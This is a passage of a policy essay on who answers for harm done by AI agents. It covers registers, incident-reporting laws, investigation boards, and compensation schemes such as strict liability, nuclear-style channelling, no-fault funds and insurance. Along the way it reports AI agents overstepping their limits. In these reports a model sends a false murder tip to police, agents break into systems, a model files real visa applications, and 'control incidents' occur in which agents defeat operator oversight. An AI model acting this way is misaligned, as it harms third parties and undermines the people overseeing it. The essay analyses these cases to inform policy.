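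Enforcement has concentrated on simpler goods. In 2024, national authorities sent a record 4,137 alerts through the EU's warning system, mostly under the older rules. Cosmetics made up more than a third of them, followed by toys and electrical appliances. An inspector can have a laboratory test a face cream for banned chemicals, but an AI agent that gives one bad answer in 10,000 may pass any test the inspector has time to run.

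A general duty therefore removes the excuse that no rule applies, but it does little to make anyone look for risks. It would help more if legislators extended it to standalone software and to business tools that can injure people.

### One name on a register

Another approach is Britain's authorised self-driving entity, a single company that agrees in advance to answer for how a self-driving car drives. Legislators could likewise require a company with enough money and expertise to accept responsibility for an AI agent before the agent gets dangerous permissions, such as control over gas appointments or a water valve. After an accident, people would then know whom to call without first working out whether the model, the application or the settings were to blame.

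Copying the rule for agents is difficult because a car needs a number plate before it can use the road, whereas anyone can download an agent and run it at home. Investigators must also be able to connect an agent's actions to the company responsible for it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that the technical standards agents use to communicate can show that an agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that permission was valid. The paper proposes an independent register that ties every agent to an identified legal person, with rules that software checks each time the agent acts and a way to withdraw the agent's authority.

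Registering each agent would be impractical if one task can create thousands of short-lived subagents. It would be simpler to register operators and have every agent carry a credential that can be traced to its operator. Singapore's framework similarly recommends that organisations give each agent its own identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent.

Drone registration offers some evidence of how such a scheme might work. Most drone owners in the United States must register with the aviation authority, and since 2023 most drones have had to broadcast an identifying signal. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that many police agencies knew little about the signal or had trouble using it. Similarly, a register of agents would not help a hacked company that did not know where to look up a credential.

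People who intend harm will not register their agents, and neither will employees who use agents without telling their employer, a practice that Blycha and colleagues believe is widespread. Registration would still work if unregistered agents could not use the services they need. A bank could reject their payments, and a valve controller could ignore their commands. A developer could still register a false owner, such as a subsidiary with no staff and $100 in the bank, so the registrar would have to check owners' finances, as Britain plans to do for self-driving cars.

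### Investigators who work across categories

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crashes in Tempe and Santa Monica, can examine the driver, the software, the company's staffing and the state's regulators in a single inquiry. It investigates accidents involving aircraft, trains, ships, pipelines and road vehicles but regulates none of them, so it has no rules of its own to defend. Companies involved in an accident can contribute technical staff to the inquiry, and federal law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes cooperation less risky for them.

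The board cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations. After a head-on collision in Connecticut in 1969, it started recommending systems that stop trains automatically. Congress did not require them on main lines until 2008, after a crash in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020. A similar board for AI could recommend fixes to legislators but could not make them itself.

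It would also need a firm legal basis. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up a Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled on the transport board, under an executive order. It published respected reports on several major hacks, though it could not compel anyone to give evidence. Because no statute protected the board, a new administration was able to dismiss its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks.

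Transport investigators also have the advantage that a crash leaves wreckage. An agent that copies a database or sends a false message may leave nothing an outsider would notice, so investigators depend on the companies that hold the logs.

### What companies have to report

Legislators have mostly required reports of severe harm. Under the EU's AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system must report a *serious incident*, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or a major disruption of critical infrastructure, once it finds that its system caused or probably caused the incident. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the cause can be difficult to establish when the model, the tools and the settings come from different companies. The supplier must also investigate, but it is not specifically required to send its findings to the authorities.

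Developers of the most capable models have separate duties, which a voluntary code of practice describes. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), companies that sign the code must first report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must also look for incidents in the news and in research papers, and let outsiders report them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, but Meta has not.

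California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the largest models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, while public bodies check their claims. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers injuries from the theft of a model or loss of control over it, some cases in which a model deceives its developer, and harm from a *catastrophic risk*, which the California State Assembly describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation.

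Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and an attorney general who suspects a violation. The Carnegie report also says California needs stronger means of evaluation. Reports submitted under the law are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The exemption protects security details, but victims whom the developer doesn't notify may not hear from the state either. Officials can still sue over safety without waiting for a report. Blycha and colleagues note that on 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other alleged attacks, accusing it of endangering the public.

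The White House went further in October 2026, when its new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) said that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It was responding to Anthropic's admission that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website. The model was supposed to use a practice form, which failed to load (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), and its statement specified no penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic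 disclosure*). The task force began a 120-day review in mid-October, which should end in February 2027, and one of its leaders is designing the reporting process.

Three federal agencies published a more precise definition the day after the task force's first meeting. Their voluntary guidance describes a *control incident*, in which an agent defeats its operator's limits or human oversight by taking significant actions that nobody told it to take. An incident counts even if it affects no outsider. The guidance also covers near misses, which most reporting laws leave out.

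### The harm that its victim never noticed

The false murder tip is a good test of these rules because the Philadelphia police did not know that a machine had written to them.

| Scheme | Would it require a report of the false tip? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No, because nobody suffered serious harm | Usually 15 days after the supplier learns of the incident |
| EU code for the most capable models | Probably not, for the same reason | 2 to 15 days |
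| California's SB 53 | No, because nobody was hurt | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| White House demand | Yes, once the developer finds it | Immediately |
| Federal guidance on control incidents | Probably covered, but reporting is voluntary | None that binds |

The deadlines would not have helped much, because most of the delay came before Anthropic found the tip. Anthropic found it 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. If California's law had covered the tip, the company would have met the 15-day deadline with six days to spare, and the police would still have waited 81 days. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that New York's RAISE Act allows only 72 hours. That limit would have shortened the wait by about six days.

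A transport-style board would not have caught the tip either, since nobody would have called the board in. A register could have identified the sender only if the police had already suspected an agent. The tip came to light because Anthropic searched its own records. An effective law would therefore require developers and large deployers to search for unexpected actions at set intervals, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and tell the people affected. The White House demand includes the duty to tell those people, according to *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026). The federal guidance already recommends tamper-resistant logs.

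A duty to search would also help in the vaccine case. The log recorded the warmer setting on the first evening, so a weekly check for unusual settings would have spared patients five weeks of useless vaccinations.

### Cost, overlap and over-regulation

Searching logs costs money. Anthropic's review of its tests found about one break-in for every 47,000 runs. No company could pay people to read that much, but software can screen the records and pass a few to a human. A small clinic could not do even this screening, so its vendor, which holds the logs of all 2,000 customers, should be responsible for it. Cost is a harder problem for regulators. If a law sends thousands of reports to an office with few engineers, the reports may go unread while everyone believes that someone has read them. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a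 sensible compromise, in which companies must report deaths and disruptions to critical infrastructure but can choose whether to report near misses.

Companies also complain about overlapping duties. If a hospital system fails in the EU, the failure might have to be reported under the rules on medical devices, AI, cybersecurity and personal data, each with its own form and deadline. Legislators can reduce the paperwork without removing the duty to report. The AI Act already limits what medical device makers must report under it, and California can accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains.

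Removing the overlap altogether is riskier because it can create a gap. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, examines the FRONTIER bill, a July 2026 proposal in Congress that would replace the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois with a federal one. The bill did not tie the federal reporting duty to the ban on state laws, so a court could strike down the duty and leave the ban in place. Neither federal nor state reporting requirements would then apply.

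The objection about candour is harder to answer. Hoefer points out that an honest report shows what engineers knew and when, which is what a prosecutor or a victim's lawyer wants. Aviation has faced this conflict since 1976, when NASA began collecting confidential reports of mistakes. Pilots who report an inadvertent violation within ten days generally avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The White House may be taking a similar approach. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software vendor's website, says that in November the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report. That protection is reasonable for near misses. If it also covered incidents with victims, a company could injure someone and avoid any regulatory penalty by reporting it.

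The broadest objection is that these duties will slow down useful technology. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the White House announced its agreement with AI companies in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with them over regulating them. One common answer is to regulate only disasters. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes a draft that would put the Commerce Department in charge, but only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake. This would give the largest risks a clear owner and spare small firms, but it would not cover the clinic's patients, the burst water main or the false tip.

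A lighter rule could cover those cases without requiring approval before sale. Most agents that sort email or write reports would need only a name on a register. The duties to test, search logs and install a physical limit would start when someone gave an agent permission to do something dangerous. The clinic could still use its agent for appointments and stock orders from the day of purchase, but would have to fit a thermostat lock before giving it access to the vaccine fridge.

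## Which compensation rules work without sorting the harm first?

Registering every AI agent's owner and adding physical safeguards such as locks would not prevent every injury. Injured people need money for treatment soon, but lawyers may argue for years about whether an agent is a product, whether anyone was careless and which insurer's exclusion applies. Some compensation rules let victims collect before those questions are settled. Britain's law on self-driving cars, for example, makes the insurer pay first.

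Even a rule that doesn't classify the harm needs a condition for payment, because no scheme can pay for every misfortune. The condition should be a fact the victim can show immediately, such as that a car was driving itself. Otherwise, the parties may end up in the same arguments the rule was supposed to avoid. The rules also differ in who ultimately pays, and so in who has a reason to prevent the next accident.

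### Lawsuits in place of new rules

The Trump administration wants liability to serve much of the purpose of regulation. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, who formerly led AI policy at the White House, consider existing liability laws more effective than new rules. Stanciuc quotes Bessent telling Congress in September that safety is surest when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

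A good argument for this view is that regulators have to predict what will go wrong, while courts deal with harm that has already happened. Developers also know more about their models than officials do, and having to pay for damage gives them a reason to use that knowledge. In Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, Gabriel Weil adds that liability naturally grows with the danger a company creates, and that courts can apply it to new technology without waiting for legislation.

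But the argument works only if creators are liable, and under existing law a developer that took reasonable care often owes nothing. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it remains unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for their instructions. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration has kept to voluntary self-policing by the leading developers. The FTC has sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic about their security incidents, but an investigation does not compensate victims. Congress would have to change the law to make Bessent's statement generally true. Senator Hawley wants that change, which Roll Call says puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

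### Strict liability for developers

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its agent causes, however careful the developer was. The victim has to prove only the loss and what caused it.

On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft law of this kind, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (Targeted News Service). It was one of many ideas that Democrats put forward before the November elections (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*), and as a discussion draft, its wording may change. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Its trigger is harm by an AI agent, so the guest with carbon monoxide poisoning would not have to show that the repairs agent was a product or that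 its maker had tested it badly.

Other proposals have narrower triggers, so victims would again have to sort the harm before they could use them. Paul Ohm's version applies only to AI cyberattacks, so it would not help patients whose clinic's own AI agent warmed their vaccines. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for states, covers only catastrophic harm from the most capable models. It treats developing them as an ultra-hazardous activity, a category courts have long used for work such as blasting, which stays dangerous even when people do it carefully. Mackenzie Arnold, a lawyer who addressed a group of senators in November 2023, wanted strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to the Institute for Law & AI. That rule would help a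 town if an attacker wrecked its water plant, but not if the town's own AI agent burst a water main.

Two further bills would settle the old dispute over whether AI is a product. Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) would treat the most capable models as products and their developers as manufacturers. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate proposal, would let people sue developers in federal court for defective design and failure to warn, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). But the patients would still have to show that the agent's design was defective. The test for that is close to negligence, and Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* traces it to influential 1998 guidance for American judges.

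The best argument for going further than negligence is that courts deciding negligence don't ask whether an activity's benefits justified its risks. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI compares AI with driving. After a crash, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the benefits of driving a heavy SUV instead of a lighter car justified the extra danger to other people. According to the post, courts in an AI case would probably ask whether the company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built that kind of system at all.

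Suppose the clinic's vendor earns an extra $1 million a year by letting its agent control refrigerators, and this causes an average of $3 million a year in harm. If the whole industry gives agents this control and nobody has established a safer practice, the vendor may win every negligence case and keep the feature. Under strict liability, it would lose $2 million a year on the feature, so it would remove it or make it safer. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) makes the related argument that it is fairer for the companies seeking vast revenues from AI to carry its risks than for society to do so.

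### The case for keeping negligence

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that negligence suits general-purpose models because it is flexible enough to apply wherever they are used, and that it takes better account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to outsiders. Most earlier writers on AI liability preferred almost any other rule to negligence.

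Those benefits matter because a developer cannot charge for all of them. If a free model is worth $100 million to the public, earns its developer $10 million and causes $20 million in harm, people are better off with it. But under strict liability the developer would lose $10 million and might withdraw the model. Under negligence, the developer would pay only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. This objection to strict liability is serious for free or cheap models, but weaker for a vendor that charges each clinic $60,000 a year.

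Ramakrishnan's version of negligence would favor victims more than the present one does. Courts would extend the duty of care to financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. They would also adopt a *malfunction doctrine*, similar to one in product liability. A case could go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model did something like an intentional wrong or a crime, or plainly fell short of the safety people can legitimately expect.

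A break-in by an agent would fit this doctrine well, and the warm refrigerator probably would too. Unlike product liability, the doctrine could cover a model that a company uses only internally, such as the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. But the patients would still have to persuade a jury, and the vendor could show how carefully it had tested the agent. The café would probably get nothing, because cancelling a gas engineer by mistake doesn't resemble a serious wrong.

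Ramakrishnan also describes a problem that no liability rule can remove. Society relies on developers to discover new risks, but fear of lawsuits gives them a reason not to investigate or disclose those risks. Strict liability would weaken one motive for this, because liability would no longer depend on whether an internal memo showed that the developer knew of a danger. Another motive would remain, because victims would still need evidence that the agent caused the harm. Ramakrishnan, a leading defender of ordinary negligence, therefore calls liability on its own inadequate and "in certain respects perverse", and urges independent checks on developers before harm occurs.

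### Collecting everything from one defendant

Under *joint and several liability*, each party responsible for an injury owes the victim the full amount. The victim collects from whichever party has money, and that party then tries to recover the others' shares. If one of them is bankrupt, the remaining defendants bear the loss instead of the victim.

A Florida case shows the appeal and the difficulty of this rule. A woman was injured on a racetrack ride at Disney World when her fiancé drove into her car. The jury put 85% of the fault on him, 14% on her and 1% on Disney. In 1987 the state's supreme court held that Disney had to pay 86% of her losses, everything except her own share. Many people thought this was unfair. Florida, like many other states, has since restricted the rule, so the victims of the Key Largo crash cannot collect the Tesla driver's share from Tesla.

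The model product liability bill would let courts apply the rule to developers, distributors and deployers, with each paying according to its actual contribution in the end. The Future of Life Institute would also void business contracts that pass a leading developer's liability to other companies. Without that provision, a developer could pay the victims and then use an indemnity clause to recover the money from a small customer, which might close as a result. Several states have considered joint liability for developers and deployers too, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*

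This rule gives rich companies a reason to choose their customers carefully, since they may have to pay for a customer's mistakes. Victims also don't have to explain how the model, the application and the settings combined to cause an accident. But the rule cannot make a second party liable. If the clinic is liable and the vendor is not, the patients' compensation still depends on what the clinic can pay.

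### How nuclear law chooses the payer

*Channelling* directs all claims for one kind of accident to a single named party. Most countries with nuclear power channel claims for nuclear accidents to the plant's operator. People living nearby can claim without working out whether a valve supplier, a builder or a technician caused the accident. The result is nearly the same in the United States, where other companies can in theory be liable but the operator's insurance covers them as well.

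Congress passed the American law, the Price-Anderson Act, in 1957, because private insurers would not offer enough cover for an industry with almost no accident record. The money now comes in layers:

1. The operator of each large plant buys $500 million of private insurance.
2. If claims exceed that, the owners of every large reactor in the country contribute, up to about $166 million per reactor. With some 95 reactors in the scheme, this adds nearly $15.8 billion.
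3. Liability stops at the total, about $16.3 billion. Congress has promised to consider further compensation above that, but victims have no automatic right to it.

Owners pay at most about $25 million per reactor a year, so the full payment could take more than six years unless the government advanced the money.

The scheme worked quickly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers set up an office nearby and paid living expenses to families who had left their homes. They spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs. The scheme did less for people who believed that radiation had made them ill, because channelling establishes whom to sue but victims still have to prove the cause. In 1996 a federal judge dismissed the claims of about 2,000 residents because they lacked sufficient evidence that they had received a harmful dose.

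The shared pool also gives each owner a financial interest in the safety of its rivals. Soon after Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry founded its own inspection body, whose experts visit plants and press managers to fix weaknesses. Leading AI developers might watch one another as closely if each had to contribute after another's disaster.

Critics object that the ceiling is a subsidy, because the industry doesn't have to insure against damage above it. Estimates of the subsidy vary widely because nobody knows how likely a very large accident is. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year, while the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 in 2008. The critics are right in principle whatever the figure. The ceiling could also prove far too low, since compensation after the Fukushima disaster in Japan has exceeded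 ¥10 trillion, several times the American ceiling.

Copying the nuclear scheme for AI would raise two difficulties. Nuclear operators are large companies, but the operator of an AI agent may be a clinic with $1 million, so legislators would do better to channel claims to the vendor or the model's developer. The event that triggers compensation is also harder to define. Instruments can detect a release of radiation, but when a refrigerator warms up, someone has to decide whether the agent, the thermostat or an employee was responsible before calling it an AI accident.

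### Two funds for vaccine injuries

A *no-fault fund* pays for certain injuries without requiring proof of who was to blame. The United States has two for vaccines, and they can treat people with the same injury very differently.

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986 in response to lawsuits that were driving makers of childhood vaccines out of the market. It pays for the programme with a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. A table lists recognised injuries for each vaccine and how soon they must appear. If a claimant's injury matches the table, the programme presumes the vaccine caused it, unless the government proves another cause. Other claimants must prove causation. By 2025 the programme had compensated more than 12,000 people, roughly half of those whose claims it had decided, and had paid about $5 billion.

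Covid-19 vaccines went into a separate programme for emergencies. These were the main differences between the two in 2025.

| | Childhood vaccine programme | Emergency programme |
|---|---|---|
| Time to file | Three years from the first symptom | One year from the injection |
| Who decides | Judicial officers, and courts on appeal | Health officials, with no appeal to a court |
| Pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | Nothing |
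| Legal fees | The programme pays reasonable fees, even for many failed claims | The claimant pays |

The Government Accountability Office found that by mid-2024 the emergency programme had received more than 13,000 Covid-related claims, had decided only about a quarter of them, and had found very few claimants eligible.

Suppose that a pharmacist gives a customer a flu vaccine in the left arm and a Covid-19 vaccine in the right, and injures both shoulders by placing the needles badly. The left shoulder injury is covered by a programme that pays for pain, but the right is covered by one that doesn't. A vaccine moves to the first programme only after federal health officials recommend it for routine use in children or pregnant women and Congress taxes it. Officials had recommended Covid-19 vaccines, but by 2025 Congress had not taxed them. With these funds, people no longer had to argue about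 who was to blame, but they had to argue about which fund covered a claim.

An AI fund would also need a list, which would leave some people out. Even the more generous vaccine programme would probably reject the clinic's patients, because it compensates people injured by a vaccine, and theirs failed to work. New Zealand's public scheme comes closer to avoiding this problem. Since 1974 it has covered almost any injury from an accident, and in return people generally give up the right to sue for compensation. It would pay for the broken hip in the drug case regardless of how the chatbot was classified. But it distinguishes accidents from illness, so a patient with measles would have to show that medical treatment had caused the infection.

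Funds can also weaken the incentive to prevent harm. Careful and careless vaccine makers pay the same tax, and prevention depends on the FDA's testing of vaccines before sale. No regulator tests most AI agents before sale, so an AI fund would have to charge developers according to their accident records, or careless ones would have little reason to improve.

### What insurers can price

Compulsory insurance means victims can be paid even if the responsible party is poor. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comment that insurance probably will not work without liability. A company that owes nothing for an accident has no loss to insure, and forcing it to buy a policy will not make it more careful. The usual solution is to require liability insurance, as nearly every American state does for motorists. A legislature could instead require a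 policy that pays victims without proof of fault.

Insurers can price AI accidents that are frequent and independent of one another. Suppose each of the 2,000 clinics that buy from the vendor has a 1-in-500 chance per year of injuring patients at a cost of $2 million. An insurer can expect about four claims a year, costing $8 million in total, so it needs to collect $4,000 from each clinic, plus enough to cover its own expenses. In a bad year it might face eight claims, which it can cover from reserves.

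A fault shared by all the clinics is harder to insure, even if the average cost stays the same. If there is a 1-in-500 chance per year that one faulty update injures patients at all 2,000 clinics, the expected cost is still $8 million a year, but the insurer owes $4 billion in the year it happens. If every clinic has to buy insurance and no insurer will cover them all, the requirement effectively bans the product. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress dealt with a similar shortage by agreeing to share insurers' losses from terrorism. It could do the same for AI, and taxpayers would then carry part of the risk.

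Compulsory insurance also depends on enforcement and adequate coverage limits. Roughly one in seven American motorists is uninsured, and many states' minimum limits would barely cover a week in intensive care. A similar law for AI agents would miss many people who install one at home, as a register would.

### Who bears the $3 million?

The clinic's losses were $200,000 for stock, $800,000 for new vaccinations and $2 million for the 20 patients who became ill. The table keeps the earlier assumptions, including that the clinic has $1 million and pays for new vaccinations first. It adds some new ones:

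- The strict liability rule covers only the illnesses, and the vendor cannot recover any of that money from the clinic.
- Under channelling, the vendor has to carry enough insurance for the claims.
- Pain and suffering account for 40% of what the ill patients lost, and the stingier fund prevents them from suing anyone for the rest.

| Rule | Patients | Clinic | Vendor | Insurers or fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
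| Present law | $1.74 million | $1 million | $60,000 | $200,000 |
| Strict liability for the vendor | Nothing | $740,000 | $2.06 million | $200,000 |
| Joint and several liability, vendor not at fault | $1.74 million | $1 million | $60,000 | $200,000 |
| Joint and several liability, vendor 10% at fault | Nothing | $1 million | $1.8 million | $200,000 |
| Channelling to the vendor | Nothing | $740,000 | $60,000 | $2.2 million |
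| Fund on the childhood programme's terms | Nothing | $740,000 | $60,000 | $2.2 million |
| Fund on the emergency programme's terms | $800,000 | $740,000 | $60,000 | $1.4 million |
| Compulsory cover for the clinic, $1 million limit | $740,000 | $1 million | $60,000 | $1.2 million |
| Compulsory cover for the clinic, $2 million limit | Nothing | $740,000 | $60,000 | $2.2 million |

The contrast is sharpest under joint and several liability, where a finding that the vendor was 10% at fault raises its bill from $60,000 to $1.8 million. The increase is this large because the clinic can repay only $260,000 of what the vendor pays the patients. Vendors would fight hard against such a finding, and the dispute would delay payment to the patients.

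Channelling and the better fund look identical in the table, but they affect later behaviour differently. Channelling would probably raise the vendor's premium, which would give the vendor a reason to stop its agents from warming refrigerators. A fund with a flat levy would charge the vendor the same amount after a payment as before.

### Testing the objections

A common objection is that deployers will take less care if developers pay. How much less depends on what else the deployer stands to lose. If the vendor were strictly liable, the clinic would still lose $740,000, so it would still want a lock on its refrigerator. The surveyors are a more worrying case because most of their possible loss was the guest's claim. If the agent's developer paid it, they would have little financial reason to check cancelled gas visits. Legislators could deal with this by letting the developer recover money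 from a deployer that ignored clear safety instructions, but only after the developer has paid the victim.

Pearson (2026) would instead shield end users from negligence claims, because AI models are too complex and unpredictable for them to manage. That makes sense for a patient who asks a chatbot about sleeping tablets, but it is a poor rule for a business that decides which equipment its agent may control, since that decision may be the cheapest place to prevent an accident. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, raises the possibility that strict liability could push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to do the customers' work itself. Victims would then more easily identify who was responsible, as they do with Waymo, but small firms could lose their businesses.

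Strict liability rewards care, though developers also complain that it punishes careful companies because it makes them pay for accidents they could not reasonably have prevented. If a careful vendor with 2,000 customers causes one $2 million accident a year, it has to add $1,000 to each customer's bill, while a careless rival of the same size that causes ten has to add $10,000.

Some legislators prefer to reward care directly. MultiState reports that proposals in several states would protect companies that follow recognised risk-management practices. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes a stronger version that gives companies immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. In principle this answers Ramakrishnan's worry, because a company with immunity has less reason to hide what it finds. But a patient injured by an audited agent would receive nothing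 from the company that made it. Immunity is easier to defend when a fund pays victims instead, as in the childhood vaccine programme.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder problem for strict liability. If the clinic had built its own agent on one, there would have been no vendor to contribute even $60,000, and the patients would have been left with $1.8 million of the loss. They could sue the model's maker, but that might be a university group with no money or a company in a country whose courts would not enforce the judgment. Kahn also warns that strict liability could curtail open-source development, since a maker cannot control what strangers do with a model after release.

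The AI LEAD Act is a partial answer. It would let deployers ask a court to drop them from a case if the developer is available and solvent, so they stay in the case when the developer isn't. But a deployer with $1 million cannot pay $2 million in injury claims. Compulsory insurance for deployers works better here because it does not depend on who made the model. The clinic would need cover before connecting any agent to the refrigerator, whether it rented or downloaded the software.

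None of these rules can make a company pay more than it has. If one faulty update led to $4 billion in injury claims, the vendor would go bankrupt long before paying them all, so the risk of a larger disaster would not make it more careful.

Weil has proposed charging companies in advance for the risk of disasters too large for them to pay for, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same fault. Suppose a type of AI agent has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $100 million, and will probably cause ten small accidents first. A court could add $10 million to the damages in each, which would give the company a reason to fix the fault before a disaster bankrupted it. But nobody can calculate the chance of an unprecedented disaster with much confidence. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times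 the victim's actual loss, and an extra $10 million for a $100,000 injury would be 100 times.

A shared pool like the nuclear industry's could pay for larger accidents than any one developer could. If ten leading developers each promised $1 billion, the pool could cover the $4 billion in injury claims, but only 1% of a $1 trillion disaster. Governments would have to pay the rest or leave the victims to bear it. A company that cannot pay for a disaster also has less reason to prevent one. These limits are a strong reason to inspect the most dangerous systems before release, whichever compensation rule a country chooses.
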